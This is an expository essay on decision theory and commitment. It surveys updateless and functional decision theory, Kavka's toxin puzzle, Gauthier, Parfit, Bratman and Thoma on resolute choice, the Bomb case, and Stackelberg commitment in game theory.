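Cole Wyeth, a researcher who writes about theories of intelligence, has proposed dividing the subject into action theory, policy theory and agent theory. Action theory is about which act is best for an agent treated as separate from the world. Policy theory is about which policy is best when other people or machines may learn about it and respond. Agent theory is about which agent to build, given that it will be a physical part of the world with limited computing power. Wyeth sees these as a ladder, with action theory the most simplified and so far the most useful in practice.

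The names distinguish causal decision theory from functional decision theory well enough, but not act-by-act maximisers from committed agents. Resolute Ulysses and the gambler in the two-stage game both stick to their plans, and Ulysses does so although the sirens know nothing about his. Neither needs an environment that responds to policies. Wyeth's division depends on how much of the agent's connection to the world a theory takes into account, whereas resoluteness is about how an agent's later choices relate to her earlier ones.

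*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) proposes the name "commitment theory" for what updateless theories study. LessWrong is the forum where much of the work on these theories appeared. The essay invites the reader to make a "great commitment" to always do, from now on, what it would have been good to have precommitted to. At the cash machine, someone who has made this commitment pays even if they still think paying is irrational. Decision theory would then be the study of which choices are rational, and commitment theory the study of "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational". The dispute between causal and evidential decision theory would remain part of decision theory, while the question of whether to condition on observations would belong to commitment theory.

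The proposal is attractive partly because a causal decision theorist could accept it without giving up any view about rational acts. It also makes clear that someone has to work out what the great commitment covers. One reader, for example, asked whether they had just precommitted to demanding nine dollars out of ten whenever they split money with someone. But the name suggests a moment when the agent binds herself, and the updateless agent doesn't need one.

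The proposal's author doubts that it ultimately works, because a full defence of such choices must address which possibilities are real. Wei Dai objected to conceding the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a theory on which agents should always do what is rational. Dai feared that making the idea easier to accept now would leave people with more confused concepts later. The author replied that rationality might have two facets, one for each theory.

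### Do the two sides answer different questions?

There may be no real conflict if rationality has two facets. MacAskill distinguishes a *criterion of rightness*, which determines which acts are right, from a *decision procedure*, a method for choosing. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly, and will do better with rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces. On this view, causal and evidential decision theory are criteria for acts. Functional decision theory mostly looks like an account of which procedure an agent should run, so MacAskill concludes that it is "not playing the same game" as the other two.

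MacAskill instead proposes applying causal decision theory to everything separately, including acts and character. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though, if other people can tell what someone is like, the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. His proposal is modelled on global consequentialism, which assesses acts, rules, motives and everything else by their consequences, as Ord explains in *How to be a consequentialist about everything*. Supporters of global consequentialism complain that a theory of acts alone doesn't cover character. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that this complaint doesn't justify adopting global consequentialism. In the hitchhiker case, at least, a theory of acts already applies to character, because acquiring a disposition to pay is an act, and a good one if done in the desert.

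The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly distinguishes plans that are *rationally choosable* from plans that are *rationally implementable*. A plan is choosable if it would be a rational choice when whole plans are the options. It is implementable if the agent can carry it out by choosing rationally at each point. Schwarz shows that, under some forms of causal decision theory, a choosable plan may not be implementable even when the agent's basic desires are stable and she learns nothing relevant along the way. So a theorist can ask whether a plan is choosable and whether it is implementable for the same agent, and get different answers.

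Wyeth also leans towards treating the questions as separate, and wants separate fields for them. But assessing dispositions by causal decision theory does not reproduce everything updateless agents do. The essay on commitment theory describes a counterfactual mugging that the agent did not foresee, with a coin that was always going to land tails. Once she knows this, no disposition she could now cause herself to have would get her the 10,000 dollars.

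### Demski's case for a real disagreement

Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, rejects the reconciliation in *Coherent Care*. Demski describes three ways to approach decision theory: as a search for the best advice, as the design of procedures that choose well, and as an attempt to understand the agents we find in nature. These approaches correspond roughly to Wyeth's three fields, but Demski treats them as perspectives on one subject.

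The reconciliation fits the advice approach, because an adviser considers the agent at one moment, with the beliefs, preferences and available acts she has then. Demski calls this combination a "decision point". In transparent Newcomb, an act-by-act maximiser who sees a full box takes both boxes, while an updateless agent takes only the full one. If a decision problem is just a decision point, these choices look like answers to separate questions, one about acts and the other about policies.

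Demski objects that a decision point does not show whether the agent could ever be in the situation described. In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking is harmless. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90 percent of people with it smoke, but only 10 percent of people without it do. Then 90 percent of smokers have the lesion. But if everyone enjoys smoking and follows causal decision theory, everyone smokes, and only half of smokers have the lesion. These statistics are therefore false for a population of such agents, even though an agent can believe them without breaking any rule of probability.

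Demski therefore defines a *decision problem* as a function, possibly with some randomness, that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world. A decision procedure assigns an act to every decision point. To see how a procedure performs, we run it wherever the problem requires, including at decision points that a predictor only imagines. Transparent Newcomb fits this definition because the predictor can check what any procedure does on seeing a full box, fill the box accordingly, and then let the procedure choose.

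The next step is *calibration*. A problem is calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it supplies match what happens when we run that procedure. The smoking lesion problem, as usually told, is not calibrated for causal decision theory, so Demski thinks it unfair to judge the theory by it. There are two ways to make the idea exact:

- Under *observation calibration*, the agent's probabilities after an observation must equal the true probabilities given that observation. A predictor may still consider what she would do after an observation that never occurs.
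- Under *subjective-state calibration*, her probabilities must match how often things are true when she is in that state of belief. This includes the times when a predictor is only imagining her.

In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks the real agent for money if a coin lands tails and consults an imagined agent if it lands heads. Under observation calibration, both agents are certain that the coin landed tails. Under subjective-state calibration, the agent must think heads and tails equally likely, because the same state of belief occurs equally often with each. She then pays even if she maximises utility act by act, for the same reason as the agent who might be Omega's copy.

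Demski considers observation calibration more general because it allows predictors to imagine situations that never happen. Anyone who accepts observation calibration and judges procedures by their average utility over the whole problem has to prefer the updateless procedure in transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging. Defenders of causal and evidential decision theory can no longer reply that their theories answer a separate question about acts, because the problem evaluates whole procedures.

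The argument's weak point is that it judges agents by average utility over the whole problem, a standard the other side disputes. *You're Not One "You"* makes this objection with a smaller bet, in which Alice accepts a coin toss that pays Bob 2 dollars on heads if a predictor expects Clare to pay 1 dollar on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, so she likes the deal, which is worth 50 cents on average. Clare cares only about herself and refuses to pay. The essay treats one person before the toss, after heads and after tails as three separate agents like these. Updateless agents do better by the standards of the person before the toss, but that is no reason to adopt her standards. The other side's appeal to what is best after tails is equally circular.

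MacAskill also doubts that expected utility from a prior is a good standard. Suppose I thought I preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that I prefer hummus. By the prior, it seems, I should still choose avocado. Demski replied below MacAskill's post that the best policy by the prior is to eat whichever I turn out to prefer. If I was 70 percent confident that I preferred avocado, and the sandwich I prefer is worth 1 and the other 0, that policy has an expected value of 1 and "always avocado" has an expected value of 0.7. Demski's reply resolves the sandwich case but not Clare's, because her best act differs from Alice's best policy.

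Demski's last argument starts from agents in nature and is more directly relevant to Clare. An animal's heart, teeth and search for food all serve shared purposes. Demski argues that a single agent is a collection of parts and decisions that work together in this way, so good advice should not set its decisions against one another. Advice fails one test of this if another procedure would be better for at least one of the agent's decision points and worse for none.

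This test does not require paying in counterfactual mugging, because someone who is certain of tails would lose 100 dollars. It has more force in the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, which a commenter raised in reply to *You’re Not One “You”*. In one version, Omega asks for 100 dollars whichever way the coin lands, and pays 10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent who always pays gets 9,900 on heads and 9,900 on tails, while one who always refuses gets nothing. Here the agent who pays does better wherever she ends up, so the comparison no longer favours the person before the toss. (An act-by-act maximiser who sees heads will still refuse, since her refusal does not change what she would have done on tails.)

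Demski concedes that an updateless procedure needs its own prior, so no single one is best for every calibrated problem, whereas causal and evidential decision theory do not need one. Demski also concedes that real agents can be badly mistaken about their situation, and that the philosopher David Lewis thought decision theory should also advise people who lack self-knowledge. Demski would allow an agent to refuse Omega if she cares only about what happens in the real world, whichever way the coin landed there, so the disagreement over counterfactual mugging is partly about what the agent values. The two sides are therefore not merely answering different questions, but Demski's argument compels an act-by-act maximiser to change sides only if she already accepts that her possible selves share a purpose.

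### Labels that mislead

"Expected-utility maximiser" is a poor name for the agent who decides case by case. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study updateless agents who maximise expected utility, and *Functional Decision Theory* also presents its agents as maximising expected utility. The gambler in the two-stage game, meanwhile, can decide case by case without maximising expected utility.

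In *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, a "policy" is any rule that assigns actions to situations. Every agent has a policy in this sense, including an agent that picks the best available action each time, so having a policy does not make an agent committed. Commitment depends on whether the agent chose its policy as a whole and from what point of view.

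In game theory, "commitment" usually means an external constraint on the agent, often one that the other players can see. A resolute agent who could still back out has made no commitment in this sense, but philosophers are interested in her ability to follow through without such a constraint.

Even the term "functional" is ambiguous. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion among researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, Demski notes that functional decision theory may or may not be updateless. An agent could take her copies' choices into account and still refuse to pay Omega after seeing tails.

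"Irrational" is the most contentious of these labels, because using it takes a side in the dispute. As Schwarz describes the dispute, supporters of functional decision theory judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent, while their opponents ask whether each act is best when the agent performs it. MacAskill avoids the phrase "rational irrationality" because, if the disposition is rational and the act is not, no single thing is both rational and irrational.

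A precise name has to specify what the agent compares, from what point of view and with which probabilities. It must also specify what she counts as a result of each option, what makes her follow through, and any condition about other people. For example, the traveller at the cash machine might compare plans by expected utility as she saw things in the desert, count the driver's response as a result of her plan, and pay by resolve alone. Unlike "committed", this description lets us work out that she would refuse to pay Omega if she first heard of the game after the toss.

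## Is it rational to keep a commitment once its benefit is already secured?

By the time the traveller reaches the cash machine, she has already been rescued, and paying the 1,000 dollars she promised does nothing more for her. Both sides can agree that she benefited in the desert from being someone who would pay, and still disagree about whether it is rational for her to pay in the city.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle* (1983) is a starker version of this problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice, a billionaire will pay a woman a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She doesn't have to drink it to keep the money, and Kavka rules out contracts, hypnotists and similar tricks. The billionaire cares only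 about what she intends at midnight, whereas the driver in the desert wanted the traveller to actually pay.

Suppose the illness would be as bad for her as losing $10,000. If she intends to drink the toxin and then drinks it, she ends up $990,000 better off than if she had never formed the intention. Once the money is in her account, though, she would be $10,000 better off not drinking the toxin. Kavka thinks drinking it could not be rational. But if she can see at midnight that she will have no reason to drink, she presumably cannot intend to, so she does not get the million.

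### Judging a way of deliberating by its results

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier argues that she should drink. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

His main example is a story about two farmers, adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ripe next week, and his neighbour's a week later. He would like her help, but he is moving to Florida after the harvest and does not care about her or his reputation. She is good at spotting insincerity and will help only if she believes that he will help her in return. Like the traveller in the desert, he cannot sincerely promise to return her help if he decides act by act, so both harvest alone, which is worse for both than helping each other.

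Gauthier argues that the best course of action the farmer can choose is to give a sincere assurance and keep it. The farmer would do best of all if he gave the assurance, got the help and then left. Gauthier accepts that this could happen, but argues that the farmer cannot choose it as a whole, because giving a sincere assurance includes intending to honour it.

Gauthier concludes that a way of deliberating is rational if and only if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting the actions it makes possible as well as those it leads to. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. McClennen takes a similar view, and both hold that an agent who did well to adopt the plan to drink the toxin is rationally required to drink it.

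Gauthier also asks what someone should do if the billionaire would accept a mechanical guarantee. She could lie strapped to a couch all night, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin. A million dollars would be worth both the bad night and the day's illness. But if she simply decides to drink the toxin and then drinks it, she gets the same money without the bad night.

Some philosophers reply that agents who decide each act separately do badly in such cases only because somebody is rewarding irrationality. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, answers that a predictor responds to what people will do, whatever their reasons. A traveller who would pay because she dreads the guilt gets her ride, even though paying is rational for her by anyone's standard. A traveller who would keep the money because of a mistake in her reasoning is left in the desert. So the driver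 is not rewarding irrationality as such, although this does not show that paying is rational for a traveller who feels no guilt.

### Gauthier's later test

In the 1980s, Gauthier held that it is rational to act on an intention if forming it maximised expected utility. In *Assure and Threaten* he adds a condition. When the time comes to follow through, the agent must still expect to end up better off than if she had made no commitment at all. The cases in which following through is rational, even though deviating would pay more, then have the form

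$$V(\text{deviate}) > V(\text{follow through}) > V(\text{no commitment}).$$

In the toxin puzzle, the three values are 1,000,000, 990,000 and 0.

A failed threat does not meet this condition. Suppose two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane. When one proposes to stop contributing, the other threatens to let the lane fall apart, although he would rather maintain it alone than lose it. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he loses a lane he could have kept by maintaining it himself had he never made the threat. Carrying out the threat is therefore irrational, and because he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make it. Gauthier admits that this new test undercuts his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

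The test also rules out some attractive promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, mutual help is worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Exchanging help has an expected value of 6.4, so he would like to promise it. But if his luck is bad, keeping his word leaves him with 0 when he could have had 5, and by the later test he should break it. So the only promise he can make is to help if his luck is good. The neighbour expects 8 from that promise and 9 from refusing to help, so she refuses, and he gets 5.

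The table applies both versions of Gauthier's theory to these cases and to counterfactual mugging, assuming the agent knew about Omega's game before the coin toss and planned to pay.

| | Value with no commitment | Value of following through | Earlier theory | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin puzzle | 0 | 990,000 | drink | drink |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | 0 | 999,000 | pay | pay |
| Harvest with bad luck | 5 | 0 | help | don't help |
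| Failed threat | a lane he maintains alone | no usable lane | carry it out | don't carry it out |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | 0 | −100 | pay | refuse |

Gauthier relaxes the test by letting agents adopt policies as well as single commitments. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating today may cost more than it brings in, but it is still rational if the firm is better off than it would have been without the policy. By the same reasoning, someone who had already won $10,000 because of her policy of paying Omega could rationally pay when a later toss landed tails.

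### Judging a plan from its end or its beginning

The philosopher Michael Bratman also thinks that rational agents sometimes stick to a plan against their current preferences, but he focuses on how they will view their choice when the plan is over. His *no-regret condition* counts against abandoning a plan if the agent will later regret doing so.

In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man wears a device that passes a current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take one more step. At the highest settings he would be in agony, and he would give up the whole fortune to be back at 0. If he plans to stop at 15, he will want to move to 16 when he gets there. Bratman says that he should stop as planned,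 since giving way to such preferences leads to a result he will regret.

In the toxin puzzle, someone who took the money and didn't drink the toxin has a million dollars and nothing to regret, so looking back from the end gives no reason to drink. Bratman disagrees with Gauthier and McClennen here. The traveller who walks away from the cash machine has nothing to regret either, unless she feels guilty. The no-regret condition therefore supports following through against temptation, when the plan's benefit is still to come, but not when the benefit is already secure. Bratman has since moved away from the idea of acting against one's current preferences, and now suggests that there may be rational pressure to change them.

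Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that even the self-torturer needs to be resolute. They compare him to someone who takes a break from writing a memo to surf the web. One more second online never determines whether she finishes the memo, but enough extra seconds will stop her from finishing. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that because she has the goal of finishing, she is permitted at many moments to do something other than what would be best at that moment. On their view, she is rational if she does this often enough to get the memo written, and she needs no plan to stop surfing at a particular time. Their account doesn't help with the toxin, because drinking it doesn't contribute to any goal that the person offered it still has to reach.

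Greene asks from what earlier moment one should judge a plan. Suppose a psychologist has deposited a billion dollars in a woman's account if she predicted that the woman would accept a gift of 1,000 dollars. A second psychologist has later deposited a million if he predicted that she would refuse it. Each is right 90 percent of the time. Leaving out money that is already settled, the two plans have these expected values:

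| When she judges the plan | Accept the 1,000 | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Before both predictions | 900,101,000 | 100,900,000 |
| Between the two predictions | 101,000 | 900,000 |
| After both predictions | 1,000 | 0 |

The rule "Do what it was once best to plan" therefore gives her no definite answer. Greene proposes that she follow the plan that was best at the very beginning. He prefers to count from the beginning of everything rather than from her birth, because it would be arbitrary for her choice to depend on whether a prediction was made just before or just after she was born.

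### A rational disposition to act irrationally

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) accepts that it can be in our interests to be trustworthy, and rational to make ourselves trustworthy. But he denies that this makes it rational to keep a promise when keeping it is worse for us.

In one of Derek Parfit's examples, two men on a desert island can read each other's dispositions. One has a bomb and tries to enslave the other by threatening to set it off. The second man's only protection is to become someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's early theory, refusing is rational even though it means death, because it was reasonable to acquire the disposition to ignore threats. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion.

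Gauthier later required that the disposition must have made the agent's life better overall. Parfit therefore adds to his example that ignoring threats once saved the man's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has been good for him overall, so on the revised view he should still refuse to hand over the coconut and die minutes before his rescue. The case is also a problem for Gauthier's comparison between having a policy and having none, because the man would have died long ago without the policy.

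Gauthier could say instead that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is good for the agent. The man could then rationally hand over the coconut. But the farmer could also rationally leave for Florida, because being trustworthy helps him while he is asking for help, not after he has received it. Parfit argues that no version of the view gives Gauthier the answers he wants about both promises and threats.

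Parfit also imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. The robber sees him take it and knows what it does, so nothing the man does while insane helps to convince the robber that threats are useless. In this state, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit finds it very hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was. This example has less force than the coconut case against *Assure and Threaten*, where Gauthier assesses ways of deliberating, because a man in a drugged frenzy is hardly deliberating.

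Gauthier first argued from the standard self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. He reasoned that we would do better if we came to believe his own theory, so believing it is rational on the standard theory. Parfit reports an objection from Shelly Kagan. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard theory is false, its recommendations do not matter. In *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, Dean (1997) replies that the standard theory could be right about choices in a fixed environment, where Gauthier's theory gives the same answers. Choosing a policy before dealing with anyone could be such a choice.

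In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier no longer starts from the standard theory, but Parfit thinks he still confuses usefulness with truth. A demon might reward people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. The belief would then be useful, but it would still be false. Gauthier replies that beliefs can be judged by their truth, which does not depend on how anyone reasons, whereas acts have no standard of success apart from good deliberation. Parfit thinks acts do have a separate standard, which is how well they can be expected to turn out for the agent. Much of the dispute rests on this disagreement, which the toxin puzzle cannot settle because each side describes the puzzle in its own terms.

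### Changing back after the gain

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, raises what he calls the *reversion problem* for Gauthier's theory. Suppose it is rational for an agent to become a constrained maximiser because doing so benefits her. Once her partner has cooperated, she benefits from becoming a straightforward maximiser again. By Gauthier's reasoning, that disposition is now the rational one, and so are the acts it produces. MacIntosh argues that the same acts end up rational under both versions of Gauthier's theory as under the ordinary theory, so neither version makes promises or threats rational.

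Dean replies that if a policy is the best one for a situation, it cannot become the wrong policy just because that situation arises. The traveller always knew that being someone who pays would mean standing at a cash machine with nothing further to gain. This is a good answer to the question of which policy is best for the hitchhiker case as a whole. But MacIntosh is asking which disposition is best from now on, and Dean's reply does not show that this is the wrong question.

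MacIntosh's own solution is again for the agent to change what she wants. If making a commitment would serve her present aims, it is rational for her to acquire new aims that keeping it would serve. She could then make sincere threats as well as sincere promises.

### Is there still a choice to make?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory also raises a dilemma for defenders of resolute choice. If the agent's preferences already reflect her concern for her commitments, she simply does what she prefers when she keeps her word. If she will keep her word even though she does not prefer to, perhaps she is not really free to choose at the later "choice point". She would then be like Ulysses tied to the mast, and only her earlier choice could be assessed.

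McClennen (1988) answers in a footnote to *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that his agent never acts against her preferences among the acts available to her, but may rank those acts differently from the way she would rank their outcomes taken separately. On this account, the traveller would rather have 1,000 dollars more than 1,000 less, but she prefers paying, as part of the plan she is carrying out, to walking away. She pays freely, and not because she counts keeping promises as a further good in the outcome. Someone who accepts separability will object that the plan is over and should no longer affect how she ranks the two acts.

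Andreou's view of preferences as comparative evaluations offers another way out, because it lets a person freely do the act she ranks lower.

### Are earlier and later selves one agent?

The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that what it is rational for an agent to do at a given moment depends on the agent's perspective at that moment. On this view, called *time-slice rationality*, a person's decisions at different times do not have to fit together. In an essay about updateless decision theory, DiGiovanni uses this view to argue that rationality does not require dynamic consistency.

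DiGiovanni treats a person at two times as two decision-makers who share most of their values but have different evidence. The later one has to deal with what the earlier one did, much as she would with another person's actions. If their choices together lead to a guaranteed loss, it doesn't follow that either chose badly, because neither was choosing the whole sequence.

The earlier self should bind the later one if she can, but DiGiovanni argues that merely forming an intention neither binds the later self nor obliges her to carry it out. When people do follow through, they often have an ordinary reason. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who has promised to keep a secret may keep it out of conscience. In Transparent Newcomb, an agent who planned to leave the 1,000 dollars and now sees them next to a full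 box has no such reason to leave them. DiGiovanni suspects that people overestimate how much their intentions commit them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks a question much like Gauthier's about the couch. If the traveller would be glad to rig up a bomb that would blow off her arm unless she paid, why not just pay without the bomb? DiGiovanni compares this to asking why the traveller's mother doesn't burn 5 dollars when she meets her daughter and the driver in the city and the driver, who is harmless, demands it. The mother cares about her daughter's survival as much as the daughter does, but burning money now would not help her daughter survive.

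The comparison is less exact than it looks, because the driver in the desert was judging what the traveller would do, not what her mother would do. If the ride had depended on whether the mother would burn the money, the puzzle about whether she should burn it would return. DiGiovanni could accept this and still say that she has no reason to burn it now. But the comparison cannot show that a person's earlier self has no more authority over her than a stranger would, because time-slice rationality assumes this from the start.

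DiGiovanni accepts that it could be worth convincing oneself beforehand that following through is rational. That is close to Parfit's position.

### Can anyone prove that separability is required?

Hammond's argument for expected utility relied on something close to separability. Johanna Thoma argues in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) that no argument about taking the best means to one's ends can establish separability.

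Thoma's example is Frieda, whose preferences reverse like those of the gambler in the two-stage game. She holds one of 100 lottery tickets, of which 89 win nothing. If hers is one of the other eleven, she can choose between a certain 1 million dollars and a gamble in which ten of the eleven tickets win 5 million. She prefers the gamble beforehand, but prefers the certain million if she reaches the choice.

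If Frieda is sophisticated, she will pay a small fee at the start to bind herself to gamble. She then ends up with either 5 million or nothing, minus the fee. Whichever ticket she holds, she could have saved the fee by gambling without binding herself first. So she seems to have made a mistake that she would have avoided if her preferences were separable.

Thoma replies that this depends on what Frieda's ends are. Suppose they include facing particular prospects, where a prospect is the possible outcomes together with the events they depend on. Taking the guaranteed million when she gets there is right if she wants the best prospect open to her at each moment, while gambling is right if she wants to have faced the best prospect at the start. Neither end obliges her to change her preferences so that the two agree. We also could not call it irrational to choose an option that turns out worse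 whatever happens, because someone who loved certainty enough could rationally prefer a guaranteed $1 to a coin toss between $2 and $3.

If Frieda's only ends are outcomes, paying the fee is a mistake, since it leaves her with a worse outcome whichever ticket she holds. But her ends no longer determine exactly how much risk she should take. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster who wants only cookies and must decide whether to give up 40 for an even chance of 100. Either choice seems rational. In the same way, Frieda can gamble on arrival, against her preference at that moment, without failing to pursue her ends. She then avoids wasting the fee while her preferences remain non-separable.

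DiGiovanni would not accept that Frieda made a mistake, because on the time-slice view the Frieda who pays the fee and the Frieda who would take the million are separate decision-makers. Either way, Frieda is not obliged to adopt separable preferences.

Thoma's argument permits resolute choice only in cases like Frieda's, where the options differ in risk. At the cash machine, the traveller is certain to have 1,000 dollars more if she walks away. If only outcomes count, she cannot defend paying by appealing to a permissible attitude to risk, so she needs Gauthier's argument or something like it.

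### The Bomb case

MacAskill devised the best-known objection to always following the best policy. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* gives a revised version. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. She sees a bomb in the left box that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. The right box contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. Omega, who died long ago, predicted which box she would take if she saw a bomb on the left, and put one there only if he expected her to take the right box. He made one error per trillion trillion ($10^{24}$) such predictions.

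Let $D$ be how bad it is to burn to death and $C$ how bad it is to clean up. A policy of taking the left box has an expected disutility of $10^{-24}D$, because someone with that policy almost always finds the box empty. Someone who would take the right box almost always has to clean, so the expected disutility is about $C$. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as cleaning. By that standard, an updateless agent should take the left box even while looking at the bomb.

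MacAskill considers this fatal to functional decision theory, and Schwarz calls the recommendation "insane". Some defenders answer that the agent should think of the other versions of herself who are spared the cleaning. The objection is that she has no reason to believe these versions exist.

A better defence is that the case depends on an implausibly reliable predictor. If Omega made one error in a hundred, taking the left box would be the better policy only if death were less than 99 times as bad as cleaning, and hardly anyone thinks that. Someone who faced this bomb in real life would also have good reason to doubt what she had heard about Omega. That does not answer the objection, though, because the example stipulates that she is certain that what she heard is true.

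Dean argues that constrained maximisers in general get counterintuitive results from their policy only when somebody has predicted wrongly, and this applies here too. Straightforward maximisers can do disastrously even when everyone predicts perfectly, as the traveller does if she meets a driver who never misreads anyone. Anyone who finds the Bomb case decisive should explain why one death in a trillion trillion counts for more than a death in the desert nearly every time. The critic can answer that the traveller suffers because of what she is like when the driver reads her, whereas the person with the bomb can still save herself.

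The commitment-theory essay offers a compromise in which taking the left box may be irrational, but it would be good to have made oneself into someone who would take it. This is Parfit's rational irrationality again. The essay adds that whether anyone could go through with it is an empirical question.

Not every committed agent has to take the left box. By Gauthier's later test for a single commitment, a person who had committed herself to taking the left box should break that commitment, because burning to death is far worse than the cleaning she would have faced without it. Omega would therefore predict that she would take the right box, so she would have to clean up. McClennen's resolute agent has no plan to follow if she first hears of the game when she sees the boxes.

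### Which premise each side gives up

The toxin puzzle reduces the disagreement to four premises that are each plausible but cannot all be true. The first two are that a clear-headed agent can rationally form the intention to drink the toxin, and that she can rationally intend only what she expects to be rational. Together they imply that she must expect drinking to be rational. The other two are that a rational act must serve her aims at least as well as any alternative, and that not drinking would serve them better. Together they imply that drinking is irrational.

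| Premise | Who gives it up | What they must accept |
|---|---|---|
| A rational, clear-headed agent can form the intention to drink. | Kavka | She loses the million because she is rational. |
| An agent can rationally intend only what she expects to be rational when the time comes. | Parfit | It can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. |
| An act is rational only if no available alternative would serve the agent's aims better. | Gauthier | An act can be rational although the agent knows that another would be better for her. |
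| When the time comes, leaving the toxin alone would serve her aims better. | MacIntosh | It can be rational to acquire new aims because having them pays. |

Frieda can follow through while giving up less. If her only ends are outcomes, Thoma can deny that the certain million serves those ends better than the gamble does. Frieda can then take the gamble without giving up any general premise about rational acts or intentions.

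## What does the power to commit gain, and what does it cost?

Philosophers who debate the toxin puzzle ask whether an agent should follow through when she could still back out. Game theorists usually set that question aside, assume that a player can bind herself, and work out what she gains when others see that she has done so.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of her options. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Losing an option helps only when someone else reacts to the loss, so she would gain nothing by doing this on an empty road.

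### The Stackelberg payoff

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the advantage with a small game. The *leader* chooses a row and the *follower* a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, Down is a *dominated* strategy for the leader, because Up gives her 1 more whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and plays Left, so both get 1. If the leader can first commit to Down and show the follower that she has, he plays Right and she gets 2.

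The leader can do better still by committing to a random choice. If she plays Down with probability $d$, the follower gets $1-d$ from Left and $d$ from Right, so he plays Right whenever $d$ is above 1/2. The leader then gets $3(1-d) + 2d = 3 - d$. At $d = 0.51$ that is 2.49, and she can get as close to 2.5 as she likes. The follower must know the odds, but if he also saw the result of the draw before choosing, the leader could never average more than 2. Security planners use such commitments, since a guard may want attackers to know how often she checks each gate but not which gate she will check today.

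The most a leader can get in this way is her *Stackelberg payoff*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg:

$$V_L = \max_{\sigma}\ \max_{s \in BR(\sigma)} u_L(\sigma, s).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strategy the leader commits to, which may be random, $BR(\sigma)$ is the set of the follower's best replies to it, and $u_L$ is the leader's expected utility. The second "max" means that a follower with several equally good replies picks the one that is best for the leader. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) calls this the highest leader payoff and distinguishes it from the lowest leader payoff, where the follower breaks ties against the leader. Both are 2.5 in Conitzer's game.

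The leader sometimes gains while the follower loses. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and its price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm can commit to making 6, the other does best by making 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. Once the follower has settled on 3, though, the leader would earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5. The leader needs a real commitment because a follower that expected this cut would make more than 3.

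The option to commit cannot hurt the leader if the follower, when indifferent between replies, chooses the one she prefers. She can commit to her strategy from a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. The follower's equilibrium strategy is then still one of his best replies, so she gets at least her equilibrium payoff. von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove a version that doesn't assume how the follower breaks ties. The possible leader payoffs then form an interval, which shrinks to a single value in all but exceptional games, and this interval is at least as good for her as the set of her equilibrium payoffs.

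The argument works only if the leader can commit to random choices. In matching pennies, the follower wins a dollar from the leader if their coins match and pays her a dollar if they don't. If she must commit to heads or tails, she always loses. If she can commit to tossing her coin, she averages 0, the same as without commitment. Commitment never raises the leader's payoff in games like this, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

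The leader must also know what the follower wants, and he must see what she has done. If he misses her commitment to Down, or prefers Left for his own reasons, she gets 0 when she could have had 1. Announcing that she will play Down is not enough, because she would gain 1 by playing Up instead. An agent with an internal commitment could get the leader's payoff without a commitment device if others can tell that she will follow through, as the driver usually can in Parfit's hitchhiker.

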